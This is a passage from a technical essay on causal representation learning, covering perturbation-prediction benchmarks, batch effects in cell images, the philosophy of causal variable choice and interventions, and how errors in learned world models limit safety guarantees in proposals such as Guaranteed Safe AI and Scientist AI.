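The approach that consistently performed best was a linear model that took its description of each perturbation from a separate set of perturbation data. Pretraining on large atlases of ordinary cells gave only a small benefit. These results fit the theoretical claim that interventions provide information that observation alone does not, although the linear model was not designed to recover causal variables.

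Other studies found similar results. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reports that a simple baseline outperformed the leading deep models. *Systema* finds that simple averages perform about as well as three established methods on ten datasets.

*A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* considers a different task, predicting how an unseen group of cells responds to a known stimulus. It is relevant here because two of the four deep models it compares, CPA and biolord, try to separate a perturbation's effect from other features of the cell. On four datasets, a calibration without a neural network did at least as well as these models.

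Later work has not clearly reversed this result. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites newer benchmarks in which foundation models do better on some measures, and describes the question as open. It recommends choosing measures that suit the intended application.

Uhler and Zhang's method was not among the seven models, so these results do not refute it. But they do set a minimum standard for validating gene programs, because a method that predicts double perturbations no better than adding the effects of the single perturbations has not shown that its programs contribute anything to the prediction. Uhler and Zhang describe the test but do not give scores that would allow this comparison.

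### Batch effects in microscope images

Biologists also photograph perturbed cells, and the hidden factors in these images include technical ones. Cells from different plates, microscopes or laboratories can look different for reasons unrelated to biology. A classifier that relies on these differences, called batch effects, will do badly on a new plate.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, tried to separate the two kinds of variation without retraining the model or using interventions. They started from OpenPhenom, a large model that learned from cell images by reconstructing hidden parts of them, and changed only its coordinates:

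1. Whitening makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives them equal variance.
2. Linear independent component analysis (ICA) then rotates them to make them as independent as possible.

Independence alone provably cannot identify the factors behind a nonlinear mixture. The rotation can suffice here because the method also assumes that the true mixing process and the model's decoder both approximately preserve distances. For example, when a white square moves sideways across a black picture, doubling a small shift doubles the number of pixels that change. Two representations that approximately preserve distances can differ by little more than a rotation or reflection, and ICA can determine the rotation if the factors are independent and not normally distributed.

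On a measure of how well each coordinate tracks a single factor, an ordinary autoencoder with ICA averaged 0.65 across four standard image collections, compared with 0.59 for the best specialised method. But on the only collection of real photographs, which show a robot setup, the autoencoder with ICA scored 0.44 and the best specialised method scored 0.51. The researchers used the true factors to choose the best training settings for each method, which a user without labels could not do.

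For the cell images, the test was to tell perturbed cells from unperturbed ones on plates that the classifier had not seen. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random perturbed example above a random unperturbed one, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for three of the six perturbed genes:

| Gene | Original coordinates | Whitening | Whitening and ICA | Whitening and random rotation |
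|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.679 |
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.725 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.792 |

ICA gave the best score for all six genes and took only about an hour on 128 processor cores. But whitening alone accounts for more than half of the gain in every case. ICA has a modest but consistent advantage over a random rotation, a comparison that isolates the effect of the choice of axes. The size of this advantage may depend on the classifier, which is built from decision trees. Each branch of a tree tests a single coordinate, so the classifier benefits when the useful information is in a few coordinates.

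Nelson and colleagues also checked how concentrated the biological information was by comparing a classifier that used the most useful quarter of the coordinates with one that used the rest. The first classifier had a relative advantage of 16% with the original coordinates, 33% after whitening and 39% after ICA.

The better results on new plates are evidence that the method partly separated biology from batch effects, using real images and no labels for the hidden factors. The evidence is indirect because nobody recorded the true technical factors. A more direct test would deliberately vary the staining or the microscope, record the changes, and check which coordinates respond. ICA also assumes that the factors are independent, so it cannot recover variables that affect one another or the causal links between them.

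## What makes a learned variable a causal one

The theorems and the light-tunnel experiments both start from a set of true variables, which nobody has for gene programs or cell images. The fourth premise, that a learned variable can be causal in a sense we can check, therefore needs a check that doesn't require knowing the true variables.

Philosophers call this the problem of variable choice. The philosopher James Woodward, who explains causation in terms of possible interventions, treats it as a problem for working scientists too, and *A model based approach to the problem of variable choice* follows him in this. Woodward holds that some sets of variables are better than others for causal analysis. In a good set, an agent can change each variable separately, the relations between variables hold under a wide range of conditions, and the causal graph has few arrows.

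### Mixed variables that obey equally good equations

Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, describes two particles on a line, at positions P1 and P2, that stay where they are unless something moves them. The same system has another description in terms of

C = 2·P1 + P2

D = P1 + 2·P2

C and D also keep their values unless something changes them, and the positions can be calculated from them. If P1 is 2 and P2 is 3, then C is 7 and D is 8. Moving the first particle to 0 changes C to 3 and D to 6. From the same starting positions, setting C to 4 while D stays at 8 moves the first particle to 0 and the second to 4. A change to one variable in either description is therefore a change to both variables in the other.

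Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends this result to linear structural equation models in general, and explores how far being able to intervene, or preferring simpler systems, helps in choosing between such descriptions. The title refers to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which an object is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the observations alone give no reason to expect the next one to be green.

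Statistics gives one reason to prefer the positions. If P1 and P2 are independent standard normal variables, C and D have a correlation of 0.8, although neither affects the other and they have no common cause. Causal discovery methods usually assume that such a correlation has a causal explanation. This assumption counts against C and D but, as with the block and the lamp, not against a 45-degree rotation. Spirtes points out that in linear models with normal noise, infinitely many sets of variables satisfy the assumption.

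Physics seems to provide a better reason. The particles are in different places, so an agent can move one and ignore the other, while changing C alone takes coordinated changes in both places. Spirtes accepts that this may be a good enough reason for particles, but doubts that it helps in the fields where researchers most need to choose variables. Inflation and gross domestic product do not occupy separate regions of space, and neither do two personality traits. A new law or drug may well act directly on a mixture of the variables a researcher has in mind.

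A poor choice of variables also makes the causal graph harder to learn. If A affects B through B := 3·A + noise, the same translation produces two variables that affect each other and have correlated noise. Spirtes knew of no algorithm that could reliably learn graphs with both features. The first stage of causal representation learning therefore matters for the second, because mixing the variables can complicate a simple graph.

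### One setting with two effects

A variable can also be too coarse. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use the example of total cholesterol, which combines LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which protects against it. Their invented numbers are:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
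| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL, independently, in 40%, so about 48% of the population has heart disease. If a doctor brings everyone's total cholesterol to medium, the rate could fall to 10% or rise to 80%, depending on how the doctor does it. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. A randomised trial of one drug would not reveal the problem, because it would produce one definite answer and would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could have the opposite effect on the heart.

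They then change the numbers so that the risk depends only on the total: 0.1 for low, 0.3 for medium and 0.8 for high. Every way of reaching a medium total now gives a risk of 0.3, so the effect is determinate. But the example also includes one disease that depends only on HDL and another that depends only on LDL, and the effect of total cholesterol on these is still ambiguous. The same variable can therefore be suitable for studying one effect and unsuitable for another. Dong (2022) concludes in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that researchers should ask whether to use a variable as a cause in a particular kind of study, rather than whether it is a cause at all.

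Data can help answer Dong's question. Among people with the same total cholesterol, heart disease is independent of the other two diseases in the determinate version but not in the ambiguous one. Under Spirtes and Scheines's assumptions, a researcher who has never heard of HDL or LDL can use this difference to conclude that the effect on heart disease is determinate.

Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, look for direct signs of an ill-defined variable. Suppose a researcher has recorded only total cholesterol, the HDL disease and the LDL disease. The two diseases are independent in the whole population. Among people with a medium total, however, someone with the HDL disease probably has high HDL and therefore low LDL, which makes the LDL disease less likely. A standard discovery algorithm infers from this pattern that both diseases affect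 cholesterol, the reverse of the true causal direction.

Total cholesterol has no noise of its own, as it normally would if that were the true graph. All its variation comes from HDL and LDL, and it shares each of these sources with one of the diseases. Independent component analysis can detect the missing noise if the sources are not normally distributed. Casini and colleagues assume that the total is an exact function of its components, so measurement error could hide the absence of noise. Still, under the stated conditions, a researcher can discover from data that a variable is badly chosen.

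### Which intervention did the experiment perform?

The examples so far assume that we know which intervention an experiment performs. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) questions this assumption. An action is something somebody does in the world, while an intervention replaces mechanisms in a model. A model makes predictions about actions only if something connects actions to interventions.

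The paper illustrates the difficulty with a dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, whose joint distribution fits B := A + noise, with A and the noise both standard normal. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that the distribution of A will not change if Omar intervenes to set B to 5.

1. Omar tries something, and B varies with a mean of 0 and a variance of 7. Sofia objects that this does not set B to 5.
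2. Omar tries something else. B is now always 5, but A is always 1. Sofia objects that Omar has intervened on A as well.
3. After a third attempt, B is always 5 and A has its old distribution. Sofia declares the prediction confirmed.

Suppose B actually causes A. The original data then fit A := B/2 + noise, with noise variance 0.5, and setting B to 5 would give A a mean of 2.5. Sofia would reject this result too, because A has changed, so the experiment could only confirm the prediction. Someone who believed that B causes A could dismiss Omar's third attempt in the same way.

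Sofia's objections sound reasonable because they follow the usual definition, under which an intervention on B leaves all other mechanisms unchanged. Woodward's definition, which Dong adopts, similarly requires that an ideal intervention affect the outcome only through its target. But to check whether an action meets this condition, Omar would already need to know some of the causal relations the experiment is meant to reveal.

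Jørgensen and colleagues add an interpretation to the causal model, a rule that determines which actions count as which interventions. A model is valid under a rule if its prediction is correct whenever an action counts as one of the interventions being considered. One such rule counts an action as a given intervention if it gives the target variables the intended mechanisms, leaves all other mechanisms unchanged and creates no dependencies that the graph excludes. Together, these conditions fix the whole joint distribution, so an action meets them exactly when the observations match the model's prediction. The rule is therefore circular, and every causal model that fits the undisturbed data is valid under it, including both A → B and B → A.

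### Four demands that lead back to Sofia's rule

One might hope to avoid the circularity by writing down some sensible demands and looking for a rule that meets them. Jørgensen and colleagues consider these four:

1. If an action produces exactly the distribution that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
2. An action counts as two different interventions only if the model predicts the same distribution for both.
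3. Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
4. An action that creates dependencies excluded by the graph does not count as any intervention.

They prove that for every action that changes the distribution, a rule that meets all four demands agrees with Sofia's. Suppose the rule counts such an action as intervention d. By demand 4, the resulting distribution fits the graph, so the model contains some intervention e, perhaps one that replaces every mechanism, for which it predicts this distribution. If we add e to the interventions under consideration, the rule still counts the action as d by demand 3, and also counts it as e by demand 1. Demand 2 then requires d and e to have the same predicted distribution, so the prediction for d was correct.

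In Omar's second attempt, e is the intervention that sets A to 1 and B to 5. Anyone defending a model can find such an explanation after the fact, as long as the resulting distribution fits the graph.

### Rules that allow a model to fail

A model can fail only under a rule that gives up at least one of the demands. Jørgensen and colleagues use a rule that gives up demand 1 and recognises only perfect interventions to refute a model of total cholesterol. In their version, LDL and HDL are independent standard normal variables, and a heart disease score equals 2·LDL − HDL plus noise. A researcher who records only the total and the score will fit a model in which raising the total by 1 raises the average score by 0.5. Suppose someone then raises average LDL by 1, which raises the average total by 1. The score still depends on the total, so this counts as an intervention on the total. But the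 average score rises by 2 rather than 0.5, which refutes the model even if nobody knows that there are two kinds of cholesterol. Under the circular rule, the researcher could have replied that the action had also changed the mechanism of the score.

However, the rule also refutes good models. Suppose someone polishes the table and also makes the red block stop at a random position between 20 and 30. The blue block's position still depends on the red one's, so the action counts as a perfect intervention on the red block alone. But the blue block glides twice as far on the polished table as a correct model of the two blocks predicts, so the rule refutes that model.

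Another rule drops demand 2 and counts an action that changes several variables as an intervention on each of them separately. Suppose a robot puts the red block at 15 and the blue one at 60. This counts as putting the red block at 15, for which the model predicts that the blue block will be between 20 and 40. The blue block is at 60, so the correct model fails again. It would avoid this failure only if every action anyone might take behaved like an intervention on a single variable.

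A third rule counts only the simplest way of carrying out an intervention. A study of how a week of smoking affects the heart, for example, would exclude participants who also took up exercise to compensate. This matches common sense, but the result depends on what "simplest" means. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, a person moves to one of six places, three on the left and three on the right. On the left, the outer two places give a reward of +1 and the middle one gives −1. If people choose places at random, going left gives +1 two-thirds of the time. A model that predicts this is valid if the simplest way to go left is to choose evenly among the three places. But if the simplest way is the one that takes the fewest steps, the person always goes to the middle place, which is the closest, and gets −1, so the model fails.

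The measure of simplicity therefore has to come from outside the model to avoid the circularity. The paper also constructs rules that drop demand 3 or demand 4, which shows that none of the four demands follows from the other three.

Causal claims can still be tested. As Jørgensen and colleagues say, successful science often relies on protocols, conventions and background knowledge that restrict which actions count as interventions. If Omar and Sofia had agreed in advance that turning a certain valve is an intervention on B alone, a change in A would have refuted Sofia's model. Sofia could still defend her model by rejecting the agreed claim about the valve, but other experiments could test that claim.

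### What this means for learned variables

The problem is worse for causal representation learning, because many methods infer both the variables and the intervention targets from the same data. In the earlier example with two sensors, a learner that mistook a soft intervention for a perfect one found the wrong variable and still fitted every dataset. Sofia does something similar by adjusting the experiment's description to suit the model.

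The identifiability theorems avoid this circularity because they restrict the possible interpretations in advance, for instance by assuming that each environment results from a perfect intervention on a single variable. More data can refute such an assumption, as a second soft intervention does in the sensor example. Gene perturbations help further because the experimenter knows which gene each one targets, though not which gene program, before seeing its effects.

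Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that recovering the latent variables does not guarantee correct predictions about new actions. The theorems make assumptions about the environments in the training data, but the model's validity depends on all the actions people might later take. Even if every training environment changed only one variable, a later action might change several at once and refute the model under the single-variable rule.

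There is no unique causal representation. If each action changes only one variable in a set, the same is true after the variables are reordered and separately rescaled, and there is no basis for calling either set the real one. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call a representation causal, relative to a set of interventions and a rule for interpreting actions, if some causal model of it is valid for those interventions under that rule. This gives premise 4 a definition that doesn't mention true variables, but the definition is too easy to satisfy on its own, because a representation that is always zero qualifies. A useful definition needs further requirements, and Jørgensen and colleagues regard the choice of these as a neglected question.

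They also apply the point to research on language models. Developers might try to make a model more honest by training it on human feedback or on a written set of principles. In established experimental sciences, researchers often have shared conventions for deciding whether two procedures carry out the same intervention. No such convention exists here, so a causal theory of a model's honesty would have to specify which changes count as interventions on honesty and what else they may affect.

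### Prediction, discovery and certification

An established theory can provide another kind of check, because it may specify which changes should make no difference. In *Certifying Learned Variables*, Freeborn (2026) distinguishes three achievements in the use of machine learning in physics. Prediction is accuracy on new cases. Discovery is producing a quantity with the right form to be a variable in a physical theory. Certification is having good grounds to believe that the relation between this quantity and the system's behaviour would hold under every change that should be irrelevant. A classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background achieves prediction without certification, because its accuracy depends on the background staying the same.

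The range of irrelevant changes has to be defined independently of the cases where the variable's relation holds. Otherwise, as with Sofia's test, one could define the range as exactly those cases, which would make the claim empty.

Freeborn's example of a certified variable comes from the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of spins that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. In 2018, Koch-Janusz and Ringel trained a network to compress a small block of spins into one variable. The variable had to preserve as much information as possible about distant spins, and a buffer zone around the block kept the network from relying on short-range detail. They did not give the network the energy formula or a rule for compressing blocks. It learned majority rule, in which the block takes the value of most of its spins. They applied the learned rule repeatedly to estimate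 a constant that describes how correlations grow near the critical temperature, and obtained 1.0 ± 0.15. The exact value is 1.

The certificate also has support beyond this agreement. Renormalisation-group theory, which describes how a system behaves at increasingly large scales, specifies which microscopic details stop mattering at those scales, including the geometry of the grid. Other work mathematically connects the network's training objective to the variables that matter at large scales. The method also succeeded on a model of tiles covering a grid, where the right large-scale variable is much less obvious. It gave 1.00037 for a quantity whose theoretical value is 1.

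"Softness", a quantity that predicts which particles in a glass-forming liquid are about to move, is a contrasting case. It is a weighted sum of measurements of a particle's surroundings, with weights from a classifier trained to separate particles about to rearrange from stable ones. In simulations, about 90% of the particles about to rearrange have positive softness, and the energy barrier to rearrangement varies roughly linearly with it. The obstacle to certifying softness as causal is that no agreed theory specifies the changes under which its relation to the barrier should hold, and more tests under the same conditions would not remove that obstacle. Nobody has identified softness with density, stress or another known property either, but that alone would not prevent certification, since the case for the Ising variable doesn't depend on recognising it as majority rule.

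Freeborn leaves open whether softness is only a proxy or a real physical variable that nobody can certify yet. Similarly, failure to prove that a learned coordinate is causal is often weak evidence that it isn't.

However, certification is a limited solution for causal representation learning because it relies on a mature theory, and learned variables would be most valuable where no such theory exists. Physicists already had one for the magnet. For the two blocks, mechanics implies that the colour of the lamp should not affect how far a block glides, so a robot's designers could specify a range of irrelevant changes and test a learned position variable across it. Gene programs look more like softness, because biologists have no comparable theory of which differences between cell types or laboratories should leave the relations between programs unchanged.

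### Are causal variables subjective?

Some critics of causal research on language models argue that causal variables are irreducibly subjective. Causal inference requires variables, but its methods cannot validate how they are defined. Each set of variables allows some hypotheses and excludes many others that the researcher will never consider. Learning the variables from data does not avoid this choice, because researchers still select the data, the architecture and assumptions such as independence. In practice, they trust these assumptions because the results look right in familiar cases. Causal representation learning replaces a known graph with a family of possible graphs, but the family is also an assumption. The critics recommend that researchers define each variable in plain language, check by hand whether the measurements match the definition, and publish the labelling procedure with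 the code.

The two-particle example and the impossibility result both support the claim that formalism alone can't select the variables. But once somebody has specified a set of actions and a purpose, some sets of variables serve them better than others, and which ones do is a fact about the world. For example, a doctor who wants to prevent heart disease can discover that two drugs with the same effect on total cholesterol have opposite effects on patients, regardless of which variables the doctor prefers.

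Several philosophers accept this kind of relativity. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends defining causes relative to a set of variables, and describes the theory behind such definitions as having the practical goal of helping people reason about what they could manipulate. *A model based approach to the problem of variable choice* argues that limits on the available measurements, data and modelling techniques can also justify a choice of variables, and calls this the "tyranny of availability". Such a choice depends on the researcher's circumstances, but others can still criticise it.

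Premise 4 is therefore defensible in a relative form. A learned variable is causal for a given range of actions if a model that uses it predicts their effects correctly, under a rule that someone fixed before seeing the results. This adds the range and the rule to what people must specify by hand.

The two blocks at rest show that the best choice of variables can depend on which actions are available. Suppose a robot can pick up either block and put it somewhere else. If it moves the red block 10 centimetres to the right, R rises by 10 and B stays the same, but the gap B − R shrinks by 10. The positions R and B are the better variables for this robot because each action changes only one of them. A second robot can carry both blocks together on a tray or move the blue block alone. Carrying both changes R and B but not the gap, and moving the blue block changes the gap but not R, so R and the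 gap are the better pair. Recordings from before and after each action would be enough to show which pair suits each robot. If a robot can move either block alone or both together, then for any pair of variables, its model has to treat at least one action as an intervention on both.

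## How much must still be specified by hand

Before a learned variable can count as causal, people must supply a range of actions, a rule for interpreting them, and any assumptions the method's theorem requires. According to premise 5, this is less than a hand-written model would require, or easier to check.

The table compares four methods with a model of the two blocks that an engineer writes by hand, shown in the last column. Three of the methods are familiar: the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues on paired perfect interventions; CITRIS, which uses a log of interventions; and A-JEPA, which predicts codes from actions. The fourth, *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei, 2026), estimates latent variables from noisy measurements when the causal graph is already known.

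| What the designer supplies | Wu and colleagues | von Kügelgen and colleagues | CITRIS | A-JEPA | Hand-written model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of variables | Yes | Yes | One flag per object | Yes, as the code size | Yes |
| Mixing | Linear, with normal noise | Smooth and invertible | Invertible | Invertible | A detector that locates the blocks |
| Form of the mechanisms | Any | Any | Effects only between time steps | Effects only between time steps | Written out |
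| Kind of intervention | Soft or perfect | Two perfect ones per variable | Soft or perfect | Actions that also change the noise | Written out |
| Targets | Yes | Only which datasets share one | Yes, at every step | No | Yes |
| Grouping of the data | By intervention | By intervention, in pairs | Consecutive frames | Consecutive frames with actions | Not needed |
| Variable names | Yes, with the graph | No | Yes, with the flags | No | Yes |
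| Graph | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Equations | No | No | No | No | Yes |

### What the designer saves

Only the engineer has to write equations, and three of the four methods also learn the graph. So the methods mostly save the designer from specifying the model's content, such as the fact that the red block pushes the blue one and how far the blue one glides. The designer must still supply assumptions, mostly about the model's form and how the data was collected.

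These assumptions can be demanding. Wu and colleagues, for example, require any two latent variables to affect the sensors in perpendicular directions. In the earlier example with two sensors, Z1 contributes (1, 1) and Z2 contributes (1, 2), which are not perpendicular, so their method would not apply.

Learning a causal model of two blocks probably doesn't save work. An engineer can write B := R + 5 + V in a minute, while the theorem on paired interventions requires four separate datasets. But with ten objects, the engineer must decide for each of 45 pairs whether one object affects the other, and how. The learner needs 20 datasets and the number of objects, but no handwritten rules for the pairs.

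Some of the remaining knowledge is also easier to obtain. A technician who puts the blue block down by hand can be fairly sure that nobody touched the red one, without knowing anything about friction. But the technician must already have identified the blue block as a separate object, which is much of what the learner was supposed to discover. CITRIS builds in the same knowledge through its flags. A-JEPA doesn't need it, but works well only if the robot's actions happen to change the mechanisms in enough different ways.

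### Which assumptions data can refute

An assumption that people can check is less of a burden than one they have to take on trust. Most of the assumptions above have some testable consequences, but each also leaves room for rival models:

| Assumption | Data that would refute it | Rival that fits equally well without such data |
|---|---|---|
| The scene has two variables | Pictures that vary in three independent ways | R + B and R − B as the two variables |
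| The intervention was perfect | A different soft intervention on the same variable | A mixture such as Z2 − Z1 |
| Nothing has an effect within a time step | Actions under which no set of coordinates stays independent | R and the gap B − R |
| The graph is correct | A dependence that the graph excludes | Any graph that implies the same independences |
| Different states give different pictures | Identical pictures with different labels | A model with fewer variables |
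| Actions and outcomes share no hidden cause | Randomised actions with different results | A model that adds the hidden cause's effect to the action's |

A test can be impossible when a model has as many free parameters as there are numbers in the data to fit. In the example with two sensors, three datasets give three covariance matrices with three distinct entries each, or nine numbers. With the original noise variances set to 1, the model with a perfect intervention on Z2 has seven free parameters: four mixing weights, one causal weight and two new noise variances. The two remaining numbers allow two tests: whether the first intervention changes the inverse covariance matrix by a matrix of rank one, and whether Z1 has the same variance in the third dataset as in the undisturbed one.

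A soft intervention adds an eighth parameter, the weakened causal weight. But redefining Z2 can offset a change in this weight, as the earlier mix-up between soft and perfect interventions showed. The soft model therefore fits the same sets of matrices as the perfect one, and no test on these three datasets can distinguish them.

The assumption that different states give different pictures can also fail without any sign in the data. Suppose a picture's brightness depends only on the lamp's brightness multiplied by the camera's exposure time. Doubling one and halving the other leaves the picture unchanged. A learner will find a single variable, the product, and every unlabelled picture will be consistent with it.

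The way these methods train creates a further problem. Li and colleagues write their objectives as

task loss + λ · constraint,

where the constraint might be the number of arrows in the graph and the designer chooses its weight λ. Because training itself favours few arrows, finding few in the learned graph is weak evidence that the real one has few. It is more informative if a strong constraint makes the model fit clearly worse, because then the data are resisting the assumption.

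### Learned variables as measurements

In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao and colleagues treat each learned coordinate as a measuring instrument. A measurement model lists the true variables each coordinate should respond to. The list can come from an identifiability theorem or the needs of a particular study. For the two blocks and a lamp, the model might require one coordinate to respond only to R, one only to B and one only to the lamp's brightness.

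Yao and colleagues propose replacing R-squared with a score called T-MEX ("Test-based Measurement EXclusivity"). To compute it, they test whether each coordinate depends on each true variable when the others are held fixed, then count the results that disagree with the measurement model, so zero is the best score.

Three coordinates and three variables require nine tests, of which three should find a dependence and six should not. Some disagreements will arise by chance. If each test has a false-alarm rate α and detects a real dependence with probability at least β, a correct representation has an expected score of at most

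6α + 3(1 − β),

which is 0.45 for α = 0.05 and β = 0.95.

In the earlier simulations with three related variables, the well-trained encoder scored 0.12 on average, an undertrained one 1.18, and the deliberately contaminated one 2.00. Encoders with higher scores also had larger errors when Yao and colleagues used the coordinate to estimate a causal effect.

They also applied the score to 2,400 classifiers for videos from a randomised trial, which tested whether exposure to a pathogen changes how often ants groom. A classifier's output should depend on whether the ants are actually grooming, and exposure should affect the output only by changing whether they groom. High accuracy does not guarantee this. Suppose ants groom in 20% of frames in both groups, and a classifier detects all of these but also reports grooming in 5% of the other frames for unexposed ants and 15% for exposed ones. With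 groups of equal size, it is 92% accurate, but it reports grooming rates of 24% and 32% even though exposure has no effect. Among the real classifiers with accuracy above 80%, those with a score of 0 gave significantly less biased estimates of the effect than those with a score of 1.

Computing the score requires samples of the true variables, so it can check a method on labelled data but can't replace the labels. A score of zero also leaves several questions open:

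- A coordinate equal to B³ passes, although averages of it can be misleading.
- The tests can miss weak dependences, and they lose power as the number of variables to hold fixed grows.
- The true variables on the list may be as poorly chosen as total cholesterol.

Yao and colleagues count a latent causal model as true if it agrees with the results of randomised studies. The score does not measure this agreement, which needs a separate check.

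### Variables from language models

A language model could supply the names, the graph and even the equations in the first table. This idea rests on Goyal and Bengio's hypothesis, described in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), that common causal variables tend to correspond to words. The hypothesis is plausible because people often have words for things they can act on separately, such as a block or a lamp. Since no ordinary word means 0.71 times the sum of two positions, this correspondence would also help rule out rotations that the data cannot.

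Proposals differ in how much they rely on the language model. The survey *Causal MAS* (2025) cites work by Gkountouras and others in which agents learn causal models of their environment. It suggests that teams of agents could refine a shared causal model through experiments, with language models proposing hypotheses that the experiments can refute.

*Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge* (2024) gives the language model a larger role. One fine-tuned model predicts what must be true before an action can succeed, and another predicts what the action changes. For a shove, the precondition might be that the gripper can reach the red block, and the effect might be that both blocks move. Language models also generate the fine-tuning data, so the rules come largely from what the models learned from text.

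*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* discusses a third option, in which language models write the world model as a probabilistic program. People can read such a program, but according to the paper, ensuring its accuracy will probably be one of the main challenges.

This still relies on hand specification, but the many people who wrote the training text did the work, without this robot or table in mind. Their vocabulary includes poor causal variables, such as total cholesterol, and no text records how slippery a particular table is. Agreement between several language models is also weak evidence, because they may have learned the same mistake from similar text.

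A language model's proposals are easy to test because they are in words. If it proposes that the blue block's position affects the red one's, somebody can move the blue block and see whether the red one moves. An unnamed coordinate can't be tested as directly. Language models therefore support the second half of premise 5, that the remaining assumptions are easier to check, provided that somebody checks them.

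### What a safety guarantee needs from the world model

The proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* combines a world model with a safety specification, which describes acceptable effects, and a verifier, which proves or bounds how reliably the system meets the specification according to the world model. The paper's safety ranking of world models, two levels of which came up earlier, runs from 0 to 5:

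| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data and the system |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, tested against models that people have written |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

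A causal model learned from pixels is closest to Level 2, although most methods return a single model instead of a distribution over models. An audit by experts who could recognise its variables would raise it to Level 3.

When the assumptions of an identifiability theorem hold and the data are unlimited, the learner identifies the variables up to order and scale. Kori and Russo work out when such a model is good enough for control. The encoder and decoder must be inverses of each other, and a single mapping between learned and true states must preserve the transitions, the effects of actions and the utility function. The best policy in the learned model then corresponds to the best policy in the true one.

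The utility function is easy to get wrong. If the learned coordinate is B³ and the designer sets a target of 60 instead of 216,000, the planner will put the blue block at about 3.9 centimetres instead of 60.

Identifiability theorems do not bound the error of a network trained on finite data, and the light-tunnel experiments showed how large that error can be. Error bounds exist for some linear systems, but not for the camera scene.

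*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a formula for how much errors in the world model weaken a safety guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that provably meets the specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only 37%. Raising it to 99% would require an ε of about 0.00001.

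A low average error on test data does not establish such an ε, because a planner favours actions with high predicted reward, where the model's error may be well above average. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains that optimising against an overconfident model can lead to "false treasures", rewards that exist only in the model. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, since errors in observation, memory or evaluation can also lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned models with a measurable abstraction error, which is closer to what verification requires.

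Some guarantees need much less than an identified model. Suppose a glass stands 80 centimetres along the table. If the red block never stops beyond 40 and no glide exceeds 20, the blue block never gets past 65, so it cannot hit the glass. An engineer can prove this from the two limits without knowing how likely any position is. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends modelling human behaviour in a similar way, with a model that allows a set of behaviours and a verifier that checks every one. A learned model with normally distributed noise can't provide such a strict limit, because it gives every position some probability.

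Since 2024, one large programme has put less emphasis on building world models with AI. David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, led the programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In the original plan, as ARIA describes it, frontier AI would help experts build mathematical models of complex real-world systems. ARIA then dropped the second phase because it expected AI progress to deliver many of the necessary capabilities anyway, and put more effort into the language and platform for writing and checking formal models (ARIA, 2025). According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the real-world applications will now focus mainly on cybersecurity. The world model should be easier to write there, because people have already written down the rules of software.

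### Averaging over the rival models

In Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in 2025, a world model generates causal theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over these theories, each weighted by its posterior probability. The approach therefore does not depend on finding a single correct model.

Averaging over rival models is a sensible response when they fit equally well. Suppose two theories have the same weight, and one gives an action a 1% chance of causing harm while the other gives it 40%. The average is 20.5%, so a guardrail with a limit of 5% blocks the action. Ordinary training might produce a model that uses only the first theory, in which case the guardrail would allow the action.

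But if both theories fit the data equally well, the prior alone determines their relative weight, and it favours theories with short descriptions. If every extra bit halves a theory's prior weight and the second theory is ten bits longer, the average falls to about 1.04%, and the guardrail allows the action. These lengths depend on the language used to describe the theories, which is an assumption somebody has to choose. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that this choice matters and is not settled.

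Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the design into a formal argument. Each variable is now a statement in natural language, mathematics or code that is either true or false, so the variables come with names. Their case for accuracy assumes, among other things, that:

- at least one of the causal models under consideration is correct;
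- the data become informative enough about the causal structure as they grow;
- the mechanisms that govern the future also operated in the past.

Past data cannot confirm the last assumption. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that some causal models remain indistinguishable, such as one in which mass in kilograms determines mass in pounds and one in which mass in pounds determines mass in kilograms.

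The design also needs a process that turns raw sources into statements. The paper gives requirements for this process but no finished algorithm. For the robot, the process would have to turn a picture into a statement such as "the blue block is at 60 centimetres", which is what causal representation learning was supposed to learn to do.

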